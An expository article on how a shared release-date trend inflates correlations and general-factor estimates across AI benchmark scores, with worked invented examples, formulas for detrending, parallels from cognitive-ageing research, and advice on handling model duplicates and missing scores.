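# Release dates and the general factor in AI benchmark scores: how a shared trend inflates correlations and how to correct for it

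## Benchmark correlations, the general factor and release dates

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Developers and outside testers run AI models on dozens of them, from competition mathematics and software repair to graduate-level science questions. The tasks look very different, but a model that does well on one benchmark usually does well on the others. Many researchers take this as evidence of a general ability, and some publish a single number for it. But the models being compared come from different years, and newer models are better at nearly everything, so scores on two benchmarks can be correlated just because both rise with release date.

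### A small invented example

Suppose that five models, which came out at half-year intervals, take three tests and get the following percentages right.

| Model | Release | Maths | Coding | Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | January 2024 | 20 | 10 | 40 |
| B | July 2024 | 35 | 20 | 35 |
| C | January 2025 | 40 | 40 | 50 |
| D | July 2025 | 45 | 30 | 60 |
| E | January 2026 | 60 | 50 | 65 |

The three columns of scores form a score matrix, with one row per model and one column per benchmark. A battery is a set of benchmarks analysed together.

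The correlation between two columns (Pearson's r) measures how closely they follow a straight line, where 1 means a perfect rising line and 0 means no linear relation. Each model's score differs from the column average by some amount in each column. The numerator of r is the product of those two differences, added up over all models. The denominator is the square root of the product of the two columns' sums of squared differences. For maths and coding, the numerator is 850 and the sums of squares are 850 and 1,000, so r = 850 / √(850 × 1,000) = 0.92. Maths and science correlate at 0.84, and coding and science at 0.81. Spearman's rank correlation is the same calculation on the models' ranks, so it ignores how far apart the scores are.

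All three correlations are positive, a pattern psychologists call a positive manifold. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) requires every pair of benchmarks to correlate positively, with each correlation calculated from at least five models. The invented table only just meets these requirements.

To compress such a table, principal component analysis first rescales every column to a variance of 1, so the three columns have a total variance of 3. It then finds the weighted sum of the columns that varies most across models, with the squared weights constrained to add up to 1. Here the weights are 0.59, 0.58 and 0.56, which are nearly equal, as in a plain average of the three tests. This weighted sum is the first component, and its variance, 2.714, is the first eigenvalue of the correlation matrix. The other two components, which are uncorrelated with the first and with each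 other, have eigenvalues of 0.211 and 0.075. The first-component share is 2.714 / 3, or 90%.

That percentage depends on the number of benchmarks as well as on their correlations, so a high share from a very small battery is less impressive than the same share from a large one. If every pair of benchmarks correlates at 0.5, the share is 67% with three benchmarks and 52% with thirty.

Factor analysis instead splits the variance of each benchmark into a part shared with the others and a part specific to that benchmark, which includes measurement noise, and models only the shared part. In the invented table, a single factor reproduces all three correlations exactly. It accounts for 96% of the variance in maths, 88% in coding and 74% in science, or 86% of the total. The first-factor share, which is the first factor's fraction of the *common* variance, is 100%, because one factor accounts for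 everything the tests have in common. The same fifteen scores therefore give 90%, 86% or 100%, depending on the method and the denominator. Published figures for a "general factor" (one statistical dimension that accounts for most of what the benchmarks share) mix these quantities.

An analyst must also decide how many components are real. The older Kaiser rule keeps every component with an eigenvalue above 1, because a component should capture more variance than a single benchmark contributes. In small samples this rule keeps too many components, since chance correlations alone push the first eigenvalue well above 1. If the scores of 20 models on 10 benchmarks are pure noise, the first eigenvalue usually exceeds 2.

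Parallel analysis, which Horn introduced in 1965, replaces the fixed threshold with a simulation. The analyst generates many random tables of the same size, or shuffles the real columns independently, and keeps a component only if its eigenvalue exceeds the corresponding one from the random tables. This guards against noise but doesn't correct for release dates. Shuffling breaks the link between scores and release dates along with every other pattern across the columns, so a component that only reflects release dates passes as easily as one that reflects an ability.

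### From schoolchildren to language models

The idea of a general factor comes from the study of people. Spearman (1904), in *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured*, compared schoolchildren's standing in subjects such as classics, French and mathematics with their musical talent and their ability to tell two pitches apart. The measures correlated, and he concluded that dissimilar intellectual activities correlate because they are all "variously saturated with some common fundamental Function (or group of Functions)". The words in brackets allow for more than one common function, which researchers later disagreed about.

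Spearman also worried about age, which plays much the same part for children as release date does for models. In one school, pupils' class position correlated at 0.76 with their age, while their pitch discrimination was almost unrelated to age. Once he took age out of the class order, the correlation between school performance and pitch discrimination rose from 0.45 to 0.69, because age had added irrelevant spread to only one of the two measures. Release date usually correlates with *both* benchmarks in a pair, so removing it tends to lower the correlation. Revelle (2014) recounts in *Charles Spearman* that Spearman introduced factor analysis in this paper and partial correlation in a companion paper of the same year. Partial correlation controls for an outside variable and is the main tool for checking the general factor against a trend.

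Ilić and Gignac applied this approach to AI on a large scale in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2024). They downloaded the results of 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Many were near-copies, so they filtered the set with a clustering algorithm and by model name, which left 591. All 66 correlations between the 12 tests were positive. They ranged from 0.35 to 0.99 and averaged 0.73, compared with a typical average of 0.45 to 0.50 for cognitive tests in people. A general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance, compared with the usual 40 to 50% in people.

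Ilić and Gignac calculated the 65.6% from a factor model by summing the squared loadings on the general factor and dividing by 12. It is a share of total variance and corresponds to the 86% in the invented example, not to a first-component or first-factor share. Krakauer's 90%, from five benchmarks and 19 models, is a first-component share, so the two numbers measure different things, although Krakauer calls them consistent.

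Parallel analysis suggested one factor, but a one-factor model fitted poorly (0.814 on a fit index where Ilić and Gignac wanted at least 0.95). They noted that parallel analysis picks the wrong number of factors in roughly a quarter of cases. The model they settled on had a general factor, a narrower factor for knowledge and reading, and three extra links between pairs of very similar tests. Nine of the 12 tests were also parts of a single benchmark, the multiple-choice exam MMLU, and the three knowledge composites among them correlated at 0.98 or 0.99. Tests this similar will produce a strong general factor almost regardless of what else is true, and Ilić and Gignac themselves thought the similarity might have inflated theirs.

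They tested model size as one possible cause. Scores on the general factor correlated with the number of parameters, the adjustable weights that determine a model's size, at 0.54 (0.62 by rank) across 577 models. Release date was not among their predictors, though it may have mattered less there than in later work. The median model had been on the site for 147 days, and the middle half of the models fell within a range of 99 days. Submission date is only a rough guide to release date, but the sample looks like a set of models of different sizes released around the same time, whereas most recent batteries cover models released over a longer period.

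### Capability follows the calendar

In the invented table, release order correlates at 0.98 with maths, 0.90 with coding and 0.93 with science. It also correlates at 0.98 with the first component, so that component is almost the same as release order. Real data come close to this. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) estimates one capability number per model from 4,605 benchmark scores in order to track the price of AI services. Across the 757 models with a known release date, the rank correlation between capability and date was 0.880. Zhu used this as a validity check but put little weight on it, since almost any competent measure of capability would pass. That is a problem for anyone who studies correlations between benchmarks, because release dates alone are enough to put the models in roughly the right order.

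The best-known single scale shows the same climb. The Epoch Capabilities Index comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects benchmark results, and its makers compare it to an IQ test. It combined 41 benchmarks in Epoch AI's count as of June 2026. The units are arbitrary: the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet sits at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI fits the following curve to all the scores at once:

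expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is a slope that measures how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Scores on two benchmarks of the same difficulty can still rise at different rates. As a model moves from 140 to 150 on the index, its expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML, which has a shallow slope, and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI, which has a steeper one.

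Each model has the same C on every benchmark. Under this one-dimensional assumption, the formula cannot represent a model that is strong in mathematics and weak in vision, so any such difference ends up in the error term. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They wrote that one number "of course" cannot cleanly capture what a model can do, but they adopted the assumption for simplicity and checked how well it worked. For benchmarks with more than 25 scores, the predictions explained 71% of the variance on average. The errors followed a pattern. Claude models did better than predicted on a software benchmark and worse on one that involved images, while Google's Gemini models tended to do the opposite.

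The formula contains no dates, so the method does not assume any trend found in the index. Using data from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI found that the best score had risen almost linearly, by 14 points a year, since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. These models work through a problem at length before they answer. Before then, the best score among non-reasoning models had risen by 6 points a year. OpenAI's o1-mini scored about 137 at the start of the faster trend, and Claude Fable 5 reached 162 in June 2026.

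But release date leaves much of the variation in scores unexplained. The same data include six coding models that Alibaba released on a single day in September 2024. The smallest scored 87 and the largest 119, a gap equal to more than two years of progress at the frontier. When a dataset includes many small models, a good deal of spread in the scores will remain after any correction for date.

Epoch AI reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between the benchmarks in its collection. It cautions that benchmarks with sparse data over long periods will show higher correlations, because "models separated by years differ on almost any task".

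### One ability, or several that rise together

Two different explanations could fit the invented table. A single ability may have improved from model A to model E, with the three columns as imperfect measures of it. Or the developer may have had three teams, one collecting maths problems, one building coding exercises and one working on science, each of which made steady progress for two years without helping the others. Either explanation would account for high correlations, a positive manifold and a dominant first component, so the raw correlations cannot distinguish between them.

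Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, a 2025 essay, calls the two possibilities "deep" and "contingent". In the deep world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, and developers can only raise that ability. In the contingent world, each ability takes separate work, but developers pay for all of them because customers want them all. According to the essay, benchmark scores look roughly the same in both worlds.

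Epoch AI's analysis found a first component that explained about half the variance and a second that was on the borderline of being kept by parallel analysis. The second component mostly separated Claude models, which were good at agentic tasks but weaker at vision and mathematics, from the rest. Epoch AI read this as a bit of evidence for the contingent world. This evidence is weak because a borderline component can show that developers have different priorities, but not how much of the large first component comes from a common ability and how much from years of parallel effort.

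The two accounts make different predictions about models of the same age. If a common ability explains the correlation, a model that is ahead of its contemporaries in maths should tend to be ahead in coding as well. There would be no such tendency if maths and coding had improved through separate efforts that happened to keep pace with each other. This is why the effect of release date should be removed before examining correlations, although any correlation that remains could still have causes other than a single ability, such as a larger training budget.

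The answer matters to people who make or use single-number indices. Epoch AI cites the agreement between benchmarks as the motive for a one-factor index. A buyer who chooses a model by such an index assumes that the general score carries over to their task, but Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may score low and still be very capable in its field.

Adjusting AI prices for quality depends even more on the scale. Zhu could not determine whether capability has one dimension or several, because too few models had been tested on the same benchmarks for a factor analysis of the residuals. The price study did show that similar rankings do not guarantee similar price estimates. When Zhu dropped six suspect benchmarks out of the ten that tie the scale together, the ranking of models hardly changed (a rank correlation of 0.998), but one estimate of the yearly fall in log prices shrank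 from 0.89 to 0.38.

Inflated correlations are perhaps most harmful to evaluators, who sometimes infer a capability they have not measured from others they have. Ho and colleagues used their single capability number to predict time horizons, the length of task (in human working time) that a model can complete at a given success rate. They fitted the relation on about 60% of the models, validated it on the rest, and reported an R² of 0.85, compared with 0.75 for scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. The fit is strong, but the models span several years in which time horizons also grew, and any two quantities that grow over the same years will predict each other to some degree. If this shared trend accounts for most of the fit, the prediction will be least reliable for models whose abilities have not advanced together, which are the models evaluators would most want to be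 warned about.

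## How a shared trend produces correlations between benchmarks

When an analyst pools models from several years, the covariance between two benchmarks has two parts. (Covariance is the numerator of the correlation divided by the number of models, so it is the average product of the two differences from the mean.) Models that came out at the same time may differ from one another in similar ways on both benchmarks, and the average scores on both benchmarks may also move together from one date to the next. By the law of total covariance, these parts add up to the whole:

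covariance across all models = average covariance among contemporaries + covariance of the date averages

Suppose there are eight invented models, four from 2024 and four from 2026. The 2024 models score either 20 or 40 in maths and either 20 or 40 in coding, with one model for each of the four combinations. The 2026 models follow the same pattern 40 points higher, at 60 or 80. Within either year, a model's maths score does not predict its coding score, so the covariance within each year is zero. But the yearly averages rise from 30 to 70 on both tests. Each average lies 20 points from the overall mean of 50, so the covariance of the averages is 20 × 20 = 400. Each test has a variance of 500, with 100 from differences within years and 400 from the difference between years. The correlation across all eight models is therefore 400 / 500 = 0.80.

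The pooled correlation would stay high even if models that were better at maths tended to be worse at coding than others of the same year. Suppose the correlation within each year were −0.5. The within-year covariance would then be −50, and the correlation across all eight models would be 350 / 500 = 0.70. Anyone who saw only the pooled figure would probably infer a common ability and miss the trade-off.

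### The formula for straight-line trends

The law of total covariance works for a trend of any shape, but it needs an average for every date, and most datasets have only a model or two per date. Analysts usually assume a straight line instead. If scores and dates are both in standard deviations from their means, each benchmark follows the equation

score on benchmark a = R_a × date + remainder

where R_a is the benchmark's correlation with release date. R_a² is the fraction of the benchmark's variance that date explains, which leaves 1 − R_a² for the remainder. To get the correlation between benchmarks a and b, multiply their two equations together and average over models. The date-times-date term averages 1, which leaves R_a × R_b. The terms that multiply date by a remainder vanish, because a regression leaves remainders that are uncorrelated with date. The last term is the covariance of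 the two remainders, which is their correlation (the residual correlation, r_res) times their standard deviations:

r_raw = R_a R_b + r_res × √((1 − R_a²)(1 − R_b²))

This is the standard formula for partial correlation, solved for the raw correlation. The formula holds exactly for any score matrix, as long as every quantity in the formula is computed from the same models. If the real trend is curved, the formula still holds, but r_res then includes any curvature the benchmarks share, which looks like a correlation among models released at the same time.

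In the previous section's table of maths, coding and science scores for five models, maths correlates with release order at 0.98 and science at 0.93. The product of these correlations, 0.91, exceeds the raw correlation of 0.84 between maths and science, so their residual correlation is negative, at −0.85. The residual correlation is 0.46 for maths and coding, and −0.19 for coding and science. These values are mostly due to chance in such a small sample, but they show that the raw correlations, all above 0.8, are a poor guide to how scores correlate among models released at about the same time.

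Published figures from real models give a less extreme result. In Krakauer's data, release date explains 47% of the variance in scores on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, and 72% of the variance in GPQA Diamond scores. The benchmarks' correlations with date are the square roots of these shares, 0.69 and 0.85, and the trend contributes their product, 0.58, to the correlation between the benchmarks. The residual correlation of 0.47 contributes another 0.47 × √(0.53 × 0.28) = 0.18. The implied raw correlation is 0.76, and about three quarters of it comes from the trend.

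Krakauer's principal component analysis of the raw scores allows a separate check. The correlation between two benchmarks is the sum of each component's contribution, which is the product of the two benchmarks' weights and the component's eigenvalue. For GSM8K and GPQA Diamond, the first component contributes between 0.87 and 0.91. The second, on which the two benchmarks have weights of opposite sign, subtracts about 0.12, and the remaining three change the total by less than 0.05. The correlation is therefore roughly 0.75 to 0.79, in line with the formula.

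### Five benchmarks that share only a trend

The first-component share follows from the correlations. If every pair of K benchmarks correlates at the same positive r, the first component weights all of them equally. The sum of K standardised benchmarks has a variance of K + K(K − 1)r, and scaling the weights so that their squares add up to 1 divides this by K. The first eigenvalue is therefore 1 + (K − 1)r, and

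first-component share = (1 + (K − 1)r) / K

Real benchmarks never correlate equally, but using their average correlation in the formula usually gives a close approximation. Krakauer's five benchmarks have an average residual correlation of 0.71, for which the formula gives 77%, the same share that Krakauer reports.

Suppose release date explains 60% of the variance in each of five benchmarks, and the benchmarks have nothing else in common. Each benchmark's correlation with release date, R, is √0.6, or 0.775, and every residual correlation is zero, so every raw correlation is 0.775 × 0.775 = 0.60. The first component then explains (1 + 4 × 0.60) / 5 = 68% of the variance. All ten correlations are positive and one component dominates, even though a model that is ahead of its contemporaries on one benchmark is no more likely to be ahead on another.

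If the benchmarks also have a real residual correlation of 0.5, the raw correlation rises to 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.80 and the share rises to 84%. Detrending leaves only the residual correlation of 0.5 and lowers the share to 60%. The table below gives these two cases and two others.

| Residual correlation | Raw correlation | Share before detrending | Share after detrending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 68% | 20% |
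| 0.25 | 0.70 | 76% | 40% |
| 0.50 | 0.80 | 84% | 60% |
| 0.75 | 0.90 | 92% | 80% |

Between the top and bottom rows, the association among contemporaries goes from nothing to very strong. The share after detrending rises by 60 points, but the share before detrending rises by only 24. When benchmarks are equally correlated and date explains the same fraction D of each, the two shares are linked by

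share before = D + (1 − D) × share after

If release date explains 60% of the variance in each benchmark (D = 60%), only the remaining 40% can reflect a factor that the benchmarks share among models released at the same time. A published figure of 84% for the general factor's share is therefore hard to interpret without D. It corresponds to 60% after detrending if D is 60%, but to 47% if D is 70%.

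The battery in the top row would easily pass parallel analysis. Its first eigenvalue is 3.4, and when Krakauer shuffled the scores of 19 models on five benchmarks, the first eigenvalue exceeded 2.06 in only 5% of the shuffles. The same threshold helps interpret the last column of the table. Five unrelated benchmarks have a share close to 20% only in a very large sample. An eigenvalue of 2.06 is a share of 41%, so with 19 models, a detrended share of about 40% could be chance.

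### Longer periods produce higher correlations

The fraction of the variance in scores that release date explains depends partly on how long a period the analyst chooses to cover. If release dates fall evenly over T years, their variance is T²/12. If a benchmark's average score also rises by g points a year, the trend adds g²T²/12 to the variance of its scores, while the spread among models released at the same time stays the same. Suppose five benchmarks each rise by 15 points a year, scores of models released at the same time have a standard deviation of 12 points, and all residual correlations are zero.

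| Period covered | Raw correlation | First-component share |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0.03 | 23% |
| 1 year | 0.12 | 29% |
| 2 years | 0.34 | 47% |
| 3 years | 0.54 | 63% |
| 4 years | 0.68 | 74% |

The benchmarks and the models' abilities are the same in all these rows. Yet an analyst with four years of data would report a strong general factor, while one with six months of data would find almost none. Two studies of the same benchmarks can therefore disagree about the general factor just because one covers a longer release period. The effect grows with the square of the period while the trend is still small compared with the differences among contemporaries, so adding a few old models can change the result substantially. Faster progress has the same effect as a longer period, since g and T enter the formula only as a product.

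### The trend as a rank-one matrix

For a whole battery, it is easier to treat all the correlations at once. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, sets this out for a factor analysis of benchmark scores. Let b be the list of the benchmarks' correlations with release date. The correlation matrix is then

Σ = b bᵀ + S

where b bᵀ is the table of all the products R_a R_b, and S is the covariance matrix of the remainders. Every row of b bᵀ is a multiple of the same list b. Mathematicians call such a matrix rank-one, and it means that the trend adds variance in a single direction, the weighted sum of benchmarks whose weights are proportional to b. Regressing each benchmark on date subtracts exactly this piece.

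The variance that the trend adds in that direction is the sum of the squared correlations with date. If date explains 60% of the variance in each of five benchmarks, this sum is 3.0 out of a total of 5. The remainders can't reduce it, because no weighted sum has negative variance. The first component has, by definition, at least as much variance as any other weighted sum with the same scaling, so its share is never lower than the average fraction of variance that date explains. In the five-model table, that average is 88% and the share is 90%. Calculating this minimum requires only each benchmark's correlation with date, not the correlations between benchmarks.

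The trend usually contributes to the first component rather than a later one because b points in nearly the same direction as the first component's weights. Newer models do better on almost every benchmark, so the entries of b are all positive and often similar in size. The weights are too when there is a positive manifold. In the five-model table, the entries of b are 0.60, 0.56 and 0.57 when scaled in the same way as the weights, which are 0.59, 0.58 and 0.56.

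But the directions don't have to match, and detrending can then strengthen a correlation. From the formula for straight-line trends, removing the date raises a positive correlation between two benchmarks whenever

r_res > R_a R_b / (1 − √((1 − R_a²)(1 − R_b²)))

If both benchmarks correlate equally with date, the right-hand side is 1, so detrending can never raise the correlation. It can if one benchmark correlates with date much more strongly than the other. With date correlations of 0.9 and 0.3, detrending raises the correlation whenever the residual correlation is above 0.46. A residual correlation of 0.7, for example, gives a raw correlation of only 0.56, because the trend adds much more spread to one benchmark's scores than to the other's. Spearman's result on pitch discrimination was an example of this effect. The effect is stronger still if scores on one of the benchmarks fall over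 time. With date correlations of 0.5 and −0.5, a residual correlation of 0.6 gives a raw correlation of 0.2.

Detrending can also raise the first-component share of a whole battery. Suppose progress has stalled on four benchmarks, so that date explains none of their variance, but developers have recently targeted a fifth, and date explains 60% of its variance. If every residual correlation is 0.6, the raw correlation between the fifth benchmark and each of the others is only 0.38. The first-component share then rises from 62% to 68% with detrending.

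This qualifies one of the two limiting cases that Zhu uses to interpret the correction. If the general factor were only the shared trend, its loadings would be proportional to b, and its share of the variance would collapse after the adjustment. If the general factor were unrelated to date, Zhu writes, its share would be unchanged, which holds if date affects none of the benchmarks. But if the trend runs along some other dimension, detrending removes variance that is not part of the general factor, so the general factor's share rises. A small drop after detrending, or no drop, could therefore come from a weak trend or from a strong one that affects the benchmarks unevenly. Listing each benchmark's correlation with date next to the change in the share would distinguish these cases.

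### The same problem in research on ageing

Psychologists who study ageing ran into this problem long before anyone applied factor analysis to AI models. Older people tend to be slower, remember less, and see and hear less well. Many studies tested people of widely different ages once each and found that these declines shared much of their age-related variance. Some researchers concluded that the declines had a common cause.

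Hofer and Sliwinski (2001), in *Understanding ageing*, objected that covariances in samples of mixed age have several sources. People differ in where they start and in how fast they change, and either difference can make two abilities covary. But the population averages also change with age, and this alone produces a covariance between any two abilities that decline, even if the people who lose memory fastest are no more likely than others to lose speed. Hofer and Sliwinski therefore advised against using such samples to decide whether ageing processes depend on one another. Hofer, Flaherty and Hoffman (2006), in *Cross-sectional analysis of time-dependent data*, called the effect mean-induced association. They derived it algebraically and reproduced it in a simulation that sampled each person's trajectory once, as a study of mixed ages does.

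*Cross-Sectional Age Variance Extraction* (Lindenberger, von Oertzen and colleagues, 2011) contains a closely similar derivation for human abilities that change with age. Each simulated person has a starting level and a constant rate of change on two abilities, and ages are spread evenly over the period. The covariance between the two abilities includes terms for how the starting levels and rates of change covary across people, plus one twelfth of the product of the two average rates of change. This last term would be the same if everyone aged at the same rate, and it corresponds to g²T²/12 in the benchmark calculation.

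Lindenberger and colleagues used this model to test a common procedure, in which researchers estimate how much of the age-related variance in one ability, such as reasoning, is accounted for by a second, such as mental speed. They used values typical of adult cognition and set the correlation between individual rates of change to zero. They kept a correlation of 0.5 between the starting levels, so the two abilities were still partly related. The second ability accounted for between 77% and 100% of the age-related variance in the first, depending on how strongly the second was related to age. The proportion reached 100% when the second ability declined by an average of about 2.2 standard deviations over 20 years, which they considered high but realistic. They also found that complete overlap in age-related variance was compatible with any correlation between the rates of change, from −1 to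 1.

Real data show a similar gap. In studies that compared people of different ages, including some of Lindenberger's own from the 1990s, measures of sight and hearing accounted for nearly all the age differences in intelligence. In studies that followed the same people over time, changes in the senses correlated only moderately with changes in intelligence. Lindenberger and colleagues thought it reasonable to assume that the steep average decline in sight and hearing had contributed to the earlier result.

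Hofer and Sliwinski proposed dividing a mixed sample into a sequence of narrow age cohorts and estimating the associations within each, where the average has little room to change. They regarded following individuals over time as much stronger evidence. Molenaar replied in *Correct identification and explanation of age-related changes are always possible*, which called their definition of the age variable ambiguous and presented simulations in which data from people of mixed ages did identify the true sources of age-related variation. Li and Schmiedek, in *Age is not necessarily aging*, broadly agreed with Hofer and Sliwinski about the problem. The two sides are closer than Molenaar's title suggests, because a raw correlation can't separate an average trend from individual differences, but a model that includes age explicitly may be able to if its assumptions about the form of the trend are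 right. Detrending benchmark scores also depends on correct assumptions about the form of the trend.

The narrow-cohort remedy works better for AI models than for people. Researchers on ageing want to know whether abilities decline together *within* a person. A single test of people of the same age can't show this, because it mixes lifelong differences with differences in ageing. A model with fixed weights doesn't age after release. Benchmark analysts want the correlation among models released around the same time, which requires only one measurement per model.

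In people, a general factor remains even when everyone is almost the same age. In *Structure and Correlates of Cognitive Aging in a Narrow Age Cohort*, Tucker-Drob, Briley and colleagues (2014) analysed 1,091 Scottish adults who were all born in 1936 and first tested at about 70. They used several tests to estimate each of four broad abilities: visuospatial ability, processing speed, memory and crystallised ability (here mostly reading and vocabulary). A general factor accounted for 64% of the variance in these abilities, on average. The participants were so close in age that an average trend with age can't explain much of a factor this large. The 64% isn't comparable with the share of variance that a first component explains in raw test scores, because the method had already removed measurement error from the abilities. When 866 of the participants were retested three years later, the changes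 in their abilities were also correlated, and a general factor of change accounted for 48% of the variance in those changes.

The participants' ages at the first test ranged only from 67.7 to 71.4, but a slight age trend remained, with the older participants doing worse on all four abilities. AI models change much more in a year than people do around the age of 70, so a cohort of models must span a far shorter period for the trend to be negligible.

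## Choosing the models, scores and dates to analyse

The formulas so far use a finished score matrix and a list of release dates. An analyst has to construct both, and how they do so can change the apparent strength of a general factor as much as detrending does.

### The range of release dates

Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 across its benchmark collection, but this figure depends partly on which models it could compare. It kept only benchmarks where every pair shared at least five models, and reports 17 such benchmarks in its summary but 15 in its method text. It sorted them by hand into maths, coding, reasoning and other. The median correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. (The method text reverses these two numbers, probably by mistake, since the summary and Epoch AI's newsletter both give them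 in this order.) In the newsletter, Epoch AI treats the small gap as a sign of a common factor behind AI capabilities.

Five shared models is a low minimum, because two unrelated benchmarks would reach a rank correlation of 0.7 or more about 12% of the time. Five models can be ranked in 120 orders, and for any given order, 14 of the 120 have a correlation of 0.7 or more with it.

The range of release dates is a more systematic problem, which Epoch AI illustrates with two benchmarks. METR Time Horizons, from the evaluation organisation METR, covers models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and nearly any test would rank those two models in the same order. Fiction.liveBench, which tests comprehension of long stories, covers only models released since December 2024. These are close enough in ability that different benchmarks may rank them differently.

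How much a shared trend inflates the correlation between two benchmarks depends on the range of release dates among the models they have in common. METR Time Horizons can be compared with Fiction.liveBench only on models released since December 2024, but with another long-running benchmark on up to six years of models. The previous section's invented benchmarks, which share only a trend, correlate at 0.12 over one year but would correlate at 0.82 over six. Correlations in the same matrix can therefore differ just because they cover different periods. This could explain some of the gap between 0.79 and 0.68 if benchmarks in the same category tend to share more of the older models.

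A long range of release dates provides more models and a better estimate of the trend, while a short range leaves less trend to remove. A simple check is to drop the oldest year of models and recalculate the correlations. If they fall sharply, a few old models had made them much larger.

### What counts as one model

Leaderboards often list the same base model several times, once for each reasoning or effort setting. Separate rows are useful for studying effort settings, but in a study of differences between models they exaggerate the sample size and give extra weight to models with many settings. They can also create correlations between benchmarks, since more effort tends to raise many scores at once while the release date stays the same. Merging each model's rows into one changed the first-factor share considerably on the leaderboard that Zhu analysed.

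In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) kept one row per model, usually at the setting the developer emphasises. They argue that if a model had several rows, one variant's scores would nearly determine another's, and the table would look simpler than the underlying capabilities are. They merged near-duplicate versions of the same benchmark for the same reason. An alternative is to keep every configuration but reduce its weight. In the price study, Zhu weighted each row by 1/k for a model with k effort settings.

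Models with different names can also be closely related. On Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, many entries are fine-tunes (base models trained further), merges of several models' weights, or copies stored at lower numerical precision. To measure how much such groupings matter, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, divided the variance in 4,281 models' scores on the leaderboard's six benchmarks between the benchmark, the contributor, the architecture, the type of deployment (such as chat tuning or merging) and combinations of these. The last column of the table shows their shares recalculated without the differences in average difficulty between benchmarks, which disappear when each benchmark's scores are standardised.

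| Source of variation | Share of all variance | Share without benchmark difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark difficulty | 43.1% | – |
| Contributor | 8.6% | 15% |
| Architecture | 4.2% | 7% |
| Deployment | 1.9% | 3% |
| Combinations of these three | 12.5% | 22% |
| Combinations that involve the benchmark | 14.8% | 26% |
| Remainder | 15.0% | 26% |

Contributor, architecture, deployment and their combinations raise or lower the scores of a whole group of models on all six benchmarks. Together they make up almost half of the last column. Much of a general factor estimated from this leaderboard would therefore come from differences between groups of related models. The effective sample is also much smaller than the 4,281 models, which fall into 878 contributor groups and 119 architecture groups.

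These shares describe the leaderboard, not the causes of good scores. "Contributor" here means a Hugging Face account, combined with whether the model and its base are still available, so it can reflect training data, tuning methods or computing budget. The shares also depend on the statistical model. When Hardy and colleagues left out all the combinations, the contributor share rose to 13.8% and remained larger than the architecture share, which rose to 10.1%.

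To see whether related models drive a result, an analyst can leave out one family at a time and resample whole families instead of single rows when calculating confidence intervals. Krakauer left out individual models rather than families. Removing one of the 19 models rotated the first component by 1.9 degrees on average, and removing DeepSeek V3 rotated it by 5.6 degrees. DeepSeek R1, which shares a base model with V3, was also among the three most influential models, so dropping both would have been a stricter test.

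### Missing scores

Developers stop reporting old benchmarks once their models score near the maximum, and testers rarely go back to run new benchmarks on old models. Krakauer's matrix of 39 models and 14 benchmarks has scores in only 42% of its cells. It includes MMLU scores for 77% of the models, but scores on SWE-bench Verified, a newer test of software repair, for only 21%. Larger collections have even more gaps. Zeng and Papailiopoulos started with scores for 7.6% of the combinations of 188 models and 316 benchmarks. They then required at least 15 scores per model and eight per benchmark, which left 84 models and 133 benchmarks, with 23.3% of the cells filled. Because the gaps depend on when a model came out, any method of handling them can interfere with the correction for release date.

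An analyst can keep only complete cases, the models that have a score on every benchmark in the battery. Every correlation then comes from the same models, as the formula that splits a raw correlation into trend and residual requires, but the sample is small and selective. In Zhu's leaderboard data, 421 configurations had enough scores to qualify, but only 96 had scores on all twelve benchmarks, since three of the benchmarks covered just 112 to 121 configurations each. Adding a thirteenth benchmark, on images, would have left 66 at most, so Zhu excluded it from the main analysis. Zhu also limits the conclusions to models that someone had tested on the three sparse benchmarks, and those models may not resemble the rest.

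The number of models with complete scores falls quickly as benchmarks are added. Zeng and Papailiopoulos found complete blocks in their data of 42 models for four benchmarks, 11 for seven and six for thirteen. Six models can produce at most five components, so the first component of the thirteen-benchmark block would explain at least 20% of the variance even if the scores were random.

Pairwise correlations use more of the data, because each one includes every model that has both scores. This allowed Krakauer to calculate 28 correlations among eight benchmarks, with an average correlation of 0.82. But each correlation can cover a different period and set of models. In another of Krakauer's pairwise matrices, HumanEval (short programming tasks) and MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU from 2024) correlate at only 0.04. Krakauer takes this as a hint that code generation and hard general knowledge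 are nearly independent. The correlation could also be this low if it covers only a few recent models that all score near the top on HumanEval.

Pairwise correlations can also contradict one another when they come from different sets of models. If benchmarks A and B correlate at 0.9, and so do B and C, then A and C must correlate at 0.62 or more if all three correlations come from the same models. With different models for each pair, A and C might correlate at only 0.2. The resulting correlation matrix has eigenvalues of 2.38, 0.80 and −0.18. No single set of models could have produced it, because a component can't have negative variance.

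The remaining option is imputation, which fills the gaps with estimates. Zhu imputed nothing, arguing that the gaps were structural. Zhu also did not run two checks included in the analysis plan. Multiple imputation fills each gap several times with plausible values and combines the results, while full-information maximum likelihood fits the factor model directly to the scores available for each AI model. In their standard form, both methods assume that whether a score is missing can depend on recorded facts, such as release date, but not on the missing score itself. This assumption fails if a developer leaves out a result because it is poor.

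The imputation also has to use release dates. In the price study, Zhu imputed capability without using prices, which shrank the estimated link between capability and price to about 61% of its size. Imputing scores without release dates would likewise tend to weaken the link between scores and dates, so detrending would remove too little of the trend.

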